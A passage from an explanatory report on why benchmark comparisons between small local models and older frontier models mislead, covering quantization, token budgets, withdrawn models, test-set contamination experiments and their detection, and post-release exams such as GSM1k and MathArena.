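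Scores also vary between commercial hosts of the same open weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own reference copies of three large models and compared them with the hosts' versions. Some hosts cut GLM-5.2's answers short, and their versions scored at most half as much as the reference copy on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For gpt-oss-120B, the main difference was in tool use. A model uses a tool by writing a request in a set format, which the host has to recognise and pass on. Some hosts handled these requests so badly that the model scored 22% on a test of tool use, against 37% for the reference copy. Whether a 9B model on a laptop beats gpt-oss-120B could therefore depend on which host runs the larger model.

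Access to tools can also change what a test measures. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model that can run code can often solve a problem by checking every possible answer, while a model without code has to reason its way to the solution. Artificial Analysis lets models run Python on its physics test, CritPt, but gives them no tools on HLE-Diamond. We can learn little about either model by comparing one developer's score with tools to a rival's score without them.

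### Quantization

Published scores for small models usually come from the 16-bit weights, but most laptop users run a version at about four bits. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on Qwen3-4B-Thinking in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, using several methods of reducing the weights' precision. The table gives scores in per cent, and the general score is the average of three tests that need less reasoning. The last column shows how much longer the model's reasoning became.

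| Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | General | Extra working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 76.7 | 70 | 63.7 | |
| 4 bits, ParoQuant | 80.0 | 64 | 64.0 | +5% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 80.0 | 63 | 63.3 | +8% |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 50.0 | 58 | 65.3 | +43% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 63.3 | 52 | 61.0 | +49% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 20.0 | 44 | 60.3 | +276% |

At four bits, a good quantization method lowers scores only slightly, while plain rounding lowers them a lot. At three bits, even the best method lowers them noticeably. Scores on the general tests barely change, so a developer who checked a quantized model only on easy questions would miss the damage. Long calculations suffer most because a small early error can spoil everything after it. The samples are small, at 30 problems for AIME and 100 questions for the other tests, so the 6-point loss on GPQA Diamond with ParoQuant could be chance. The drop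 from 23 AIME problems solved to 15 with plain rounding is harder to attribute to chance.

Heavier compression shows the same pattern in an 8B model. *ThinkBit* (2026) compared the 16-bit Qwen3 8B with a very low-bit version. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems easier than AIME, fell from 96.9% to 92.2%, while the AIME score fell from 71.2% to 46.9%. The compression method kept training the model while lowering its precision. Without further training, the result can be much worse. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a two-bit Qwen3 8B scored only 16 to 17%, and nearly all its answers got stuck in loops or hit the token limit. A two-bit Qwen3 32B scored 60.6% at temperature 0 and 65.0% at 0.6, so smaller models seem to lose more accuracy at low precision.

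Quantized models also write more, which offsets some of the time they save. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that the models' working was about 7% longer at four bits and 22% longer at three with one common quantization method. In the experiments by Lian and colleagues, the four-bit model generated tokens up to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit model but took longer to finish a set of reasoning problems (292 seconds versus 285).

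Laptop users therefore can't be sure what score to expect. Artificial Analysis reported that Alibaba did not publish its own four-bit versions of the small Qwen3.5 models when it released them in March 2026. Users had to make one or download someone else's, and the 81.7% on the model card was not for a four-bit version.

### The same score at several times the output

A token budget is the amount of text a model may produce, or does produce, on a test. Small reasoning models tend to have very large token budgets. The four Qwen3.5 models from 0.8B to 9B each generated between 230 and 390 million tokens on the Intelligence Index in March 2026, compared with 86 million for the 397B model in the same family.

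The small models' extra output can cancel the computation saved by their size. Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of the arithmetic a model does. Qwen3.5 9B comes to 9 billion × 260 million, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The 397B model, a mixture of experts with 17B active parameters, comes to 17 billion × 86 million, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The small model therefore did about 60% more arithmetic and got a lower score, though it fits on a laptop and the 397B model does not.

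Reasoning mode is the main reason for the long outputs, and it improves scores only modestly for the tokens it uses. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B gained 7 index points for 5.5 times the tokens, and Qwen3.5 27B gained 5 points for about four times the tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. The 27B model without reasoning scored 37 with 25 million tokens, while the 9B model with reasoning scored 32 with 260 million. By the same rough measure, the 27B model did less than a third of the arithmetic, so with reasoning off it is usually the better choice for someone whose laptop can hold it. Frontier models also benefit from reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lost up to 8 points on Ku's law-school questions when he turned it off.

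According to Qwen, the Qwen3.5 models reason by default. A user who turns reasoning off to get faster replies is therefore not using the settings that produced the published scores.

When a model runs on a company's servers, the user mainly pays for the extra output in money, but on a laptop the user has to wait for it. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, the 16-bit Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote on average 1,139 tokens of working for a primary-school arithmetic problem, 7,796 for a GPQA Diamond question and 21,307 for an AIME problem. At 20 tokens a second, a laptop would take about a minute for the arithmetic problem, six and a half minutes for the science question and nearly eighteen minutes for the AIME problem. If the laptop draws 40 watts, the AIME problem uses about 12 watt-hours, so five of them would drain a 60 watt-hour battery. A frontier model with the same score, running on a server,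 might answer in a fraction of the time and use almost none of the laptop's battery.

The extra output matters much less for work that can wait. A small model can sort a thousand documents overnight with the laptop plugged in, and the 12 watt-hours for an AIME problem cost about a fifth of a cent at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Because small models are cheap per token, these jobs stay cheap even when the models write several times as much.

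Speed figures can leave out the time a user waits for an answer. A reasoning model may start producing text at once, but that text is its reasoning, and the answer comes much later. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore measures the time to the first token of the answer, including the time spent reasoning.

Frontier models have the same trade-off between score and output, so a comparison can flatter a small model by running the frontier model at a low setting. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort, but its cost rises from $0.98 to $10.04 a task. A small model could match it at low effort and still be 23 points behind at maximum effort. The choice of setting is becoming more important. The gap between the lowest and highest settings of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 points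 to 20 when Artificial Analysis moved to its newest set of tests.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, argue that testers should publish the resources used alongside scores. They compared the cost of whole benchmark runs, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. For the most cost-effective models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. But the price of running a benchmark on a typical new model stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and write more. A table that gives only scores doesn't show whether a model did well because it reasoned better or because it reasoned more.

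### Frontier models that nobody can re-run

Running the small model and the old frontier model again under the same conditions would make their scores easier to compare. This is no longer possible for many frontier models from one or two years ago, because their developers never released the weights and have since withdrawn access. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of December 2024, from its API in October 2025. In the same month, OpenAI shut down o1-mini, which DeepSeek's 8B model appeared to match. Anyone can still download the 8B model and test it with a new prompt, but the only o1-mini scores available for comparison are the old ones.

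Open weights help only partly, since somebody still has to run the model. Gundlach and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and found that the price of an old model sometimes rose, generally because the cheap hosts had dropped it. Re-running hundreds of old models also costs money, so testers estimate some of the missing scores. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis compared Qwen3.5 2B's score with an estimated score for Qwen3 1.7B, although Alibaba had released the older model's weights.

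Comparisons with a withdrawn model therefore rely on scores from old test set-ups, which can be unfair to it. A tester in 2024 may have used a short token limit and a marking program that missed correct answers, while the new small model gets a generous limit and a more accurate program. Part of the small model's apparent progress then comes from better testing. Hugging Face has archived the Open LLM Leaderboard, so its scores for over 11,000 models will stay as they are.

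Testers who kept a model's full answers can still fix some problems with its score after the model is withdrawn. Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new marking program to stored answers, from re-generation, which needs new answers from the model. Re-scoring could still correct an o1-mini score for badly extracted answers. Testing o1-mini with a different prompt, a longer token limit or a Python tool would require re-generation, and OpenAI no longer offers the model.

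## Experiments that put test questions into training data

Comparing two models under identical conditions still gives a misleading result if one of them trained on the test questions. Outsiders can rarely check for this without the training data, so several research groups have deliberately added test questions to training data and measured how much the scores rose.

### How the questions get in

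Test questions can enter training data most directly as exact copies. The web contains benchmark files, exam archives, solution write-ups and practice sheets. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them alongside the correct answer, though this doesn't prove that any model trained on them. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, could check the training data itself and found about 10% of their translation test already in a mixture of public datasets.

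Copies of test questions also turn up in the much smaller datasets for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish all of it. They found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, word for word in the data for reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model gets a reward for each correct answer. The Olmo team reports scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

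Rewording a question gets it past filters that look for copied text. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term soft contamination for training on an item that has the same content as a test question in different words. For example, MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same job with different names and another method. Translation also gets past the filters. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 56% of the language versions in 242 datasets were translations from English. A model trained on the English questions may also do better on the translations, though researchers know little about how much.

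Developers now have large models write much of their training text, often as synthetic variations on good examples. If the examples resemble a public test, many of the variations will be close to its questions, even though nobody copied them. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes generating data this way for a 0.6B model from the carmaker Xpeng. The developers generate new data from their best samples, look for weak areas in the model's test results, and add data to fix them. This is sensible engineering, but it pulls the training towards whatever the tests measure.

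Distillation can pass contamination from one model to another. A teacher model that has trained on a test question can write out a correct solution, and a student model that trains on that solution benefits. This can happen even if the student's developer filters its own web data perfectly. DeepSeek's 8B model, for example, could have inherited contamination from R1. The experiments below don't isolate this route, so they don't show how much it matters.

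Scores can also rise without any test question entering the training data. A developer who trains several versions and releases the one with the best test score is partly selecting for luck. Yang and colleagues tested a model at two points in training, 10,000 steps apart, and found that its score on MBPP rose from 36.2% to 40.5% while its score on the MATH competition problems fell from 19.1% to 17.6%. If a developer has ten equally good versions whose scores scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average.

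### Test questions in pretraining

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added test questions to the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained models from scratch with questions from seven tests, including MMLU, scattered through the text. They repeated each question between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 similar questions out of the data for comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the widely used Chinchilla rule of thumb.

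| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350M | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774M | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6B | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

With four copies of the test questions in the training data, the smallest model gains 6 points and the largest almost 16. With 144 copies, every model scores about 96%, and the smallest gains the most (54 points, against 43 for the largest) because it started lowest. Light contamination therefore raises larger models' scores more, while very heavy contamination raises smaller models' scores more, at least at these sizes.

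Further training on clean text makes a model forget the questions. With 12 copies of each question in its training data, a 124M model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. Bordt and colleagues also inserted tests four times into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, and its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average. After another 13% of the remaining training, this gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points. The 1B version forgot about six times as fast.

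Kocyigit and colleagues compared a 1B model with an 8B model, the larger being a size in the laptop range. They removed existing overlaps between the training and test data, trained both models on 325 billion tokens, and then continued training from saved copies with translation test sentences mixed in. They measured the results in BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a human one from 0 to 100. The 8B model gained up to 30 points and the 1B model about 9, and the 8B model's average gain was 2.5 times as large. Gains were much smaller, by up to 26 points, on a later year's test that was not in the data, so most of the gain did not reflect better translation. Adding only the source sentences or only their translations had little consistent effect.

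This experiment overstates the effect of size because both models trained on the same amount of text. The 8B model had about 41 tokens per parameter (twice the Chinchilla amount), and the 1B model had 325 (16 times). According to Bordt and colleagues' results, the 1B model would have forgotten more of the test even if size made no other difference.

This dilution also happens in real releases, because developers often train a whole family of models on the same data. Yang and colleagues report 36 trillion tokens of training data for Alibaba's Qwen3 family. If Qwen3 8B trained on all of it, it had 4,500 tokens per parameter, which is 225 times the Chinchilla amount and far more than the larger Qwen3 models had. Any isolated copy of a test question early in its training has probably left no trace.

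Repeated copies are a bigger concern because both groups found that models remember questions best when they recur throughout training. Copies on the web would be spread out this way in shuffled data, and a longer training run contains more of them. So evidence that a model forgets a fixed number of copies doesn't show that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens of web text has forgotten MMLU.

### Test questions in fine-tuning

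A model has less chance to forget test questions it sees during fine-tuning, because less training follows. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples, with and without questions from six tests, including GPQA, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They used half of each test's questions, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Fine-tuning without the test questions raised the average score by 11.3 points, to 38.4%. Including them raised it a further 8.8 points, to 47.2%. On AIME 2025 the score went from 24.8% to 31.6%, a difference of two problems out of 30. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.4 points on average.

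Adding the questions during reinforcement learning instead had no clear effect, perhaps because that stage gives the model only a reward, not a correct solution.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned four finished reasoning models only on test questions and solutions, which is closer to deliberate cheating than to accidental contamination. The table gives average scores on the six tests in per cent.

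| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4 | 60.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 57.1 | 2.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5 | 47.3 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8 | 69.2 | 9.4 |

Two models of about the same size differed more than fourfold in how much their scores rose. Of the two Qwen models, the 14B gained more than three times as much as the 7B. Neither a model's size nor its starting score would have predicted its gain well.

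Training on reworded test questions can raise scores as much as training on exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the reworded half and the other half. Exact copies had the same effect. The model had learned something that helps with any MuSR question, probably because the stories follow a few common patterns. Its score on a different set of detective puzzles did not change, but that score was close to chance from the start, so it is weak evidence about whether the model's reasoning had improved.

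Other tests gave different results. On ZebraLogic, training on reworded puzzles barely helped, and one method of rewording lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Training on reworded MBPP exercises added 7 points on the unseen half of MBPP and almost 12 on HumanEval, a separate programming test. These gains look more like learning to program than contamination, because a model that trains on one function for flattening lists and can then write another has acquired the skill the test is meant to measure.

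Spiesberger and colleagues also diluted the reworded MuSR questions to 500 in 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this mix beat models trained on clean data on the unseen half by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B. They call this amount realistic because it gives each test question four rewordings per 10,000 examples, the rate they estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. But MBPP consists of basic exercises that any collection of Python code will contain in some form, and they found no equivalents of MuSR questions in the same data. Qwen3.5 9B's score could rise by 11 points this way, but the experiment doesn't show that it has. Olmo's result is also shaky, because part of its gap came from the clean version getting worse, and there was no gap halfway through training.

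### Audits of released models

Searching the training data is the most reliable audit, but it is possible only if the developer publishes the data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. These are minimum figures because the search left out most of the pretraining data. Anyone with enough computing power could run the same search for K2 Horizon 7B, whose training data is also published.

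For other models, a tester can give the model part of a question and see whether it recites the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with the first 60% of each question. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
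| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, many of which could not be solved as written. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 2.4%. The Qwen models could not reproduce questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which are newer than the models, so they are not simply good at guessing how a mathematics question will end. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3.

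Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose. Much of the rise came from the model getting used to the answer format. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which cannot have been in any training data, correct rewards reliably improved the model's performance but random rewards did not. Their explanation is that the random training helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

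Neither result shows how many points memorised questions add to the published scores, because a model that recites a question might have solved it anyway. Wu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 also did better than Llama on the newer mathematics tests, so its lead can't come entirely from memorised questions. The audit does show that MATH-500 scores are poor evidence of reasoning for the Qwen2.5 models, and probably for Qwen3.

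### Why detection fails

Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for strings of words from the tests. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published versions of these filters on the reworded test questions they had confirmed were in Olmo 3's data. OpenAI's method for GPT-4, which looks for matching strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the reworded Codeforces questions and 0.3% of the reworded MBPP questions. No single method did better, and all of them together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

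When the training data is secret, testers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a question. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they trained on, so a high probability for a solution suggests that the model has seen the question. Researchers rate detectors by how often they score a randomly chosen seen question above an unseen one, where guessing would achieve 50%. On the Qwen2.5-7B model that Wang and colleagues had contaminated during fine-tuning, a simple probability detector reached 75%. LiRA, which also uses a second model for comparison, reached 89%.

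Wang and colleagues then gave the contaminated model brief reinforcement learning on clean questions, an ordinary next step in making a reasoning model. The simple detector fell to 61% and LiRA to 80%, and after 156 steps several detectors performed close to chance. The model had become more confident on all questions, so the difference in confidence between seen and unseen ones shrank. They traced the effect to clipping, a common technique that limits how much a single answer can change the model in one step. Without clipping, the simple detector lost only 2 points.

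The score gain faded less than the evidence of contamination did. After the same clean reinforcement learning, the contaminated model scored 45.6% and a model that had never trained on the test questions scored 40.5%, so about 5 of the 8.8 points remained. This is consistent with the forgetting in OLMo-7B, which took 25,000 further steps of pretraining. A few dozen steps of reinforcement learning can hide contamination while much of its effect on the score remains.

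Detection was worse still on the four finished models trained only on test questions. LiRA averaged 59%, and most other detectors were nearer 50%. The models had learned what each test's questions are like, so they were almost as confident on the half they hadn't seen as on the half they trained on. Detectors that look for memorised questions cannot catch this kind of learning.

### Developers' own checks

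Some developers check for contamination and find little. Yang and colleagues looked for copied phrases in IronLLM's pretraining data and for reworded questions in its fine-tuning data. They then removed the questions they found from eight tests and recalculated the scores. The largest fall was 1.7 points, on a set of school arithmetic problems called GSM8K, and the largest rise was 2.3 points, on MBPP. The MMLU-Pro score rose from 42.1% to 43.1%. OpenAI also checked GPT-4 and concluded that "contamination overall has very little effect on the reported results" (quoted by Bordt and colleagues). Meta estimated larger effects for Llama 3, up to 8 points on one commonsense test and 14 on another.

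A check like IronLLM's can only subtract the contamination it finds. If a is the accuracy on the flagged questions, b the accuracy on the rest, and f the flagged share of the test, the full score is fa + (1 − f)b. The change after removing the flagged questions is therefore

fa + (1 − f)b − b = f(a − b).

Suppose that a fifth of a test's questions are in the training data, and that the model gets 90% of these right and 50% of the others. It scores 58%, but would have scored 50% without contamination. Now suppose a search finds only a quarter of the contaminated questions, or 5% of the test. The other three quarters stay in the test, so the cleaned score is (0.15 × 90 + 0.80 × 50)/0.95, or 56.3%. The developer reports a change of 1.7 points when the true inflation is 8. Finding a quarter of the contaminated questions would be a good result by the standards of the filters above. The small changes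 in IronLLM's scores show that exact copies matter little, but they are weaker evidence about reworded questions in the pretraining data, where the search covered only matching phrases.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested for inflated AIME 2025 scores without searching training data for test questions. They used 90 pairs of scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, mostly from frontier models, to check whether models released after the AIME 2025 exam did better on it than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The newer models did slightly better, but chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.15). Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of inflation, though a modest amount is possible. However, models may have memorised MATH-500 too. If newer models have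 memorised more of it, their predicted AIME scores are too high, and the test will understate any inflation on AIME.

### Whether contamination favours small models

Pretraining experiments suggest that contamination should help large models more than small ones. Larger models remember more from a few copies and forget more slowly, and a small model trained on the same data as larger ones is trained on far more text per parameter. If copies of test questions on the web were the only problem, a small model's score would, if anything, be less inflated than a large model's.

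The case that small models benefit more depends mainly on what their developers do later. Fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand examples can add 5 to 10 points and takes little compute. Each diluted MuSR run took five to eight hours on a single chip, so a developer can try many versions and release the best. Developers have a reason to do this because they still advertise small models with their scores on public tests. Small models also have more wrong answers to correct, which is why the smallest model gained the most from 144 copies.

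Small models have improved much more on some public tests than on others, which limits how much of their progress contamination can explain. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best score a 13B model could reach rose over time from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These scores are under the Open LLM Leaderboard's test conditions, and small models do much better on MMLU-Pro in reasoning mode. If leaked questions alone explained the gains, MMLU-Pro scores should have risen faster, because that test is public too. Better mathematical training probably accounts for much of the difference, but MATH is also about three years older than MMLU-Pro, so its questions have had longer to spread.

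The experiments don't show whether small or large models benefit more from contamination overall. The largest model that any of these groups deliberately contaminated had 14 billion parameters, and nobody has published such an experiment on a frontier model. Kocyigit and colleagues warn that their trend may not continue above 8 billion parameters. When contamination happened during fine-tuning, the larger model benefited more in the only comparison within a model family, but two models are too few to show a general pattern.

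Release dates matter more than model sizes in the usual comparisons. When people claim that a small model matches the frontier of a year or two ago, the small model was trained when more of the tests, and more copies of them, were public. The Qwen2.5 models could recite part of AIME 2024 but none of AIME 2025, which the organisers set after the models' release. Similarly, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, cannot have trained on AIME 2025, but Qwen3.5 9B, released in March 2026, could have, though nobody has shown that it did.

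Contamination could substantially distort the measured lag between small and frontier models. In the fine-tuning experiment by Wang and colleagues, the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B scored 9 points higher on GPQA than the clean one. The frontier gains about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, so if a small model had a 9-point advantage from contamination and the older frontier model had none, the measured lag would be four or five months too short. Epoch AI estimated the full lag at 7.4 months. Most released models have probably had less exposure than this. Outsiders can't reliably confirm that without the training data, but they can compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its release.

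## Scores on questions the models cannot have seen

Testers who can't search a model's training data can still measure contamination by giving the model questions that weren't in that data. They can write new questions to match an old test, use an exam given after the model's release, or keep a test private from the start. They then compare the model's score on the public test with its score on the unseen questions.

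This gap has two parts. Suppose a model would score p on the public test without contamination, contamination adds c points, and the new questions are harder by d points. The model then scores p + c on the public test and p − d on the new questions, a gap of c + d. One model's gap isn't enough to separate c from d. If a second model has contamination c′, its gap is c′ + d, and subtracting this from the first gap leaves c − c′, the difference in contamination. This works only if d is the same for both models.

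### New arithmetic problems in an old style

In 2024 the data company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a new test modelled on GSM8K, the public set of school arithmetic problems (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote an original problem with that number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. The team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems after these checks and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's. The test cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem in it.

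The team checked that d was close to zero. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k in 15 minutes and 4.1 from GSM8K, so the new set may be slightly easier. The team also tested models whose training data predated GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets, but this check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

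The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 6B | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8B | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | −4.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 7B | 42.8 | 41.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 70B | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 |
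| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 76.0 | 75.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | undisclosed | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

The first three drops are at least 3.5 standard errors each, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They also change how the small models compare with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a widely used commercial model. Llama 3 8B trailed it by less than a point on GSM8K, but by 6 points on the new GSM1k problems. Math-Shepherd, a 7B model specialised for mathematics, led it by 6.6 points on GSM8K and by 0.4 on GSM1k, so it still matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions it could not have seen.

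The strongest models would gain little from memorising a test, so their flat scores are weak evidence that they hadn't memorised it. If a model has memorised a share m of a test and would solve a share p of the questions anyway, its score is p + m(1 − p), so memorisation adds m(1 − p). Suppose m is 20%. Llama 3 8B solves 69% of the new problems, so memorisation would add 6.2 points, which equals its observed drop. Llama 3 70B solves 90%, so memorisation would add 2.0 points, and its observed drop was 1.4. The two models could therefore have memorised the same share of the test. GPT-4o would gain 1.4 points, and its observed change of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.9, so the experiment can't rule out that GPT-4o had memorised a fifth of GSM8K.

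GPT-3.5 Turbo's result is more informative because the model had more room to gain. Memorising a fifth of the test would have added 5 points to its score, but its score fell by only 0.9 points on the unseen questions, about two and a half standard errors less than 5. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggested that the frontier models' scores held steady either because their developers filter the data better or because the models reason well enough not to need the leaked answers. They leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no drop, and they doubted that Mistral had cleaned the data for that model alone.

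Copied questions probably don't explain all the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a fairly low probability, yet had one of the largest drops. The team suspects that Math-Shepherd's synthetic training data contained information about how to solve GSM8K problems without containing the problems themselves. Developers may also have chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

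The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. With a second prompt, which used worked examples from outside GSM8K and a different answer format, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 2.3 points instead of 6.2. DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on the new questions with the first prompt, but 76.0% and 69.6% with the second. Its scores with the first prompt mostly reflected whether it followed the answer format, which hid the 6.4-point drop. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a frontier model, lost 3.5 points with the second prompt. Mostly the same model families had the largest drops with both prompts.

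### Exams that took place after a model's release

Exam boards and universities write new problems every year, so testers don't have to pay for them. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, tests models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each contest. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions, with four attempts at each problem in the answer-only contests. They prefer new contests to changing the numbers or wording of old questions, because an altered question still needs the same line of reasoning as the original.

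They also looked for contamination in the previous year's exam, AIME 2024. One exam may have been harder than the other, so they used human contestants' scores to estimate the difference in difficulty. If the top 10% of contestants needed 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, for example, a model that scored 50% on the 2025 exam should score about 60% on the 2024 one. Many models scored 10 to 20 points more on AIME 2024 than this method predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an Alibaba model, scored about 40 points more. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a student contest run by Harvard and MIT that is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

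New exams can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most of the eight were easy, and the team concluded that they did not affect the overall results.

Exams are also short, which makes their scores imprecise. MathArena gives gpt-oss-20B an average of 80.4% over four contests, with a margin of 3.4 points either way. That margin treats all 520 answers (130 problems, four attempts each) as independent, but attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 130 independent results and the margin would be 6.8 points. The true margin is between the two. By the same reasoning, the margin on a single 30-problem exam is between 7 and 14 points for a model that scores 80%. Model rankings are steadier than scores,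 with correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, a contest run by students at Carnegie Mellon.

MathArena has little data on small models. It includes only models that compete for the top score, the top open-weight score or the best score at their price, and its main table has no model between 4B and 12B parameters. The smallest model with a published size is gpt-oss-20B, which trailed GPT-5 by 6 points on AIME 2025, 13 on HMMT and 17.5 on CMIMC. The narrower gap on AIME, the most famous of the three, could be a sign of contamination, since OpenAI released both models in August 2025, after all three contests. But a harder exam can widen the gap without contamination, and CMIMC was clearly harder than AIME. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on AIME and 58.1% on CMIMC.

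*K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026), the Institute of Foundation Models' model card for a variant of K2 Horizon 7B, lists scores of 93.0% on AIME 2024, 90.7% on AIME 2025 and 86.3% on AIME 2026. Contamination would produce this pattern, because older exams have had longer to spread across the web, but so would chance. The 6.7-point fall is two problems out of 30 and less than one standard error, and another model on the same card did better on the 2026 exam than on the 2025 one. Contamination can't be ruled out for the 2026 score either, because AIME takes place in February and the K2 Horizon family came out in September 2026. The first AIME that K2 Horizon cannot have seen will be in February 2027, although MathArena's calendar also lists university contests every November, which could provide an earlier test.

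A dated exam gives a fair comparison between a small model and an older frontier model only if it took place after both were released. K2-Horizon-7B-Uno scored 90.7% on AIME 2025, above the 87.5% that MathArena gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model a year and a half older, but the exam took place before either model was released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a month after it, and the developers of K2 Horizon had nineteen months in which its problems and solutions could enter their data. An exam in 2027 would be new to both models, but testers could use it only if Google still offered Gemini 2.5 Pro. This kind of comparison is no longer possible for o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have withdrawn.

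### Private tests and their limits

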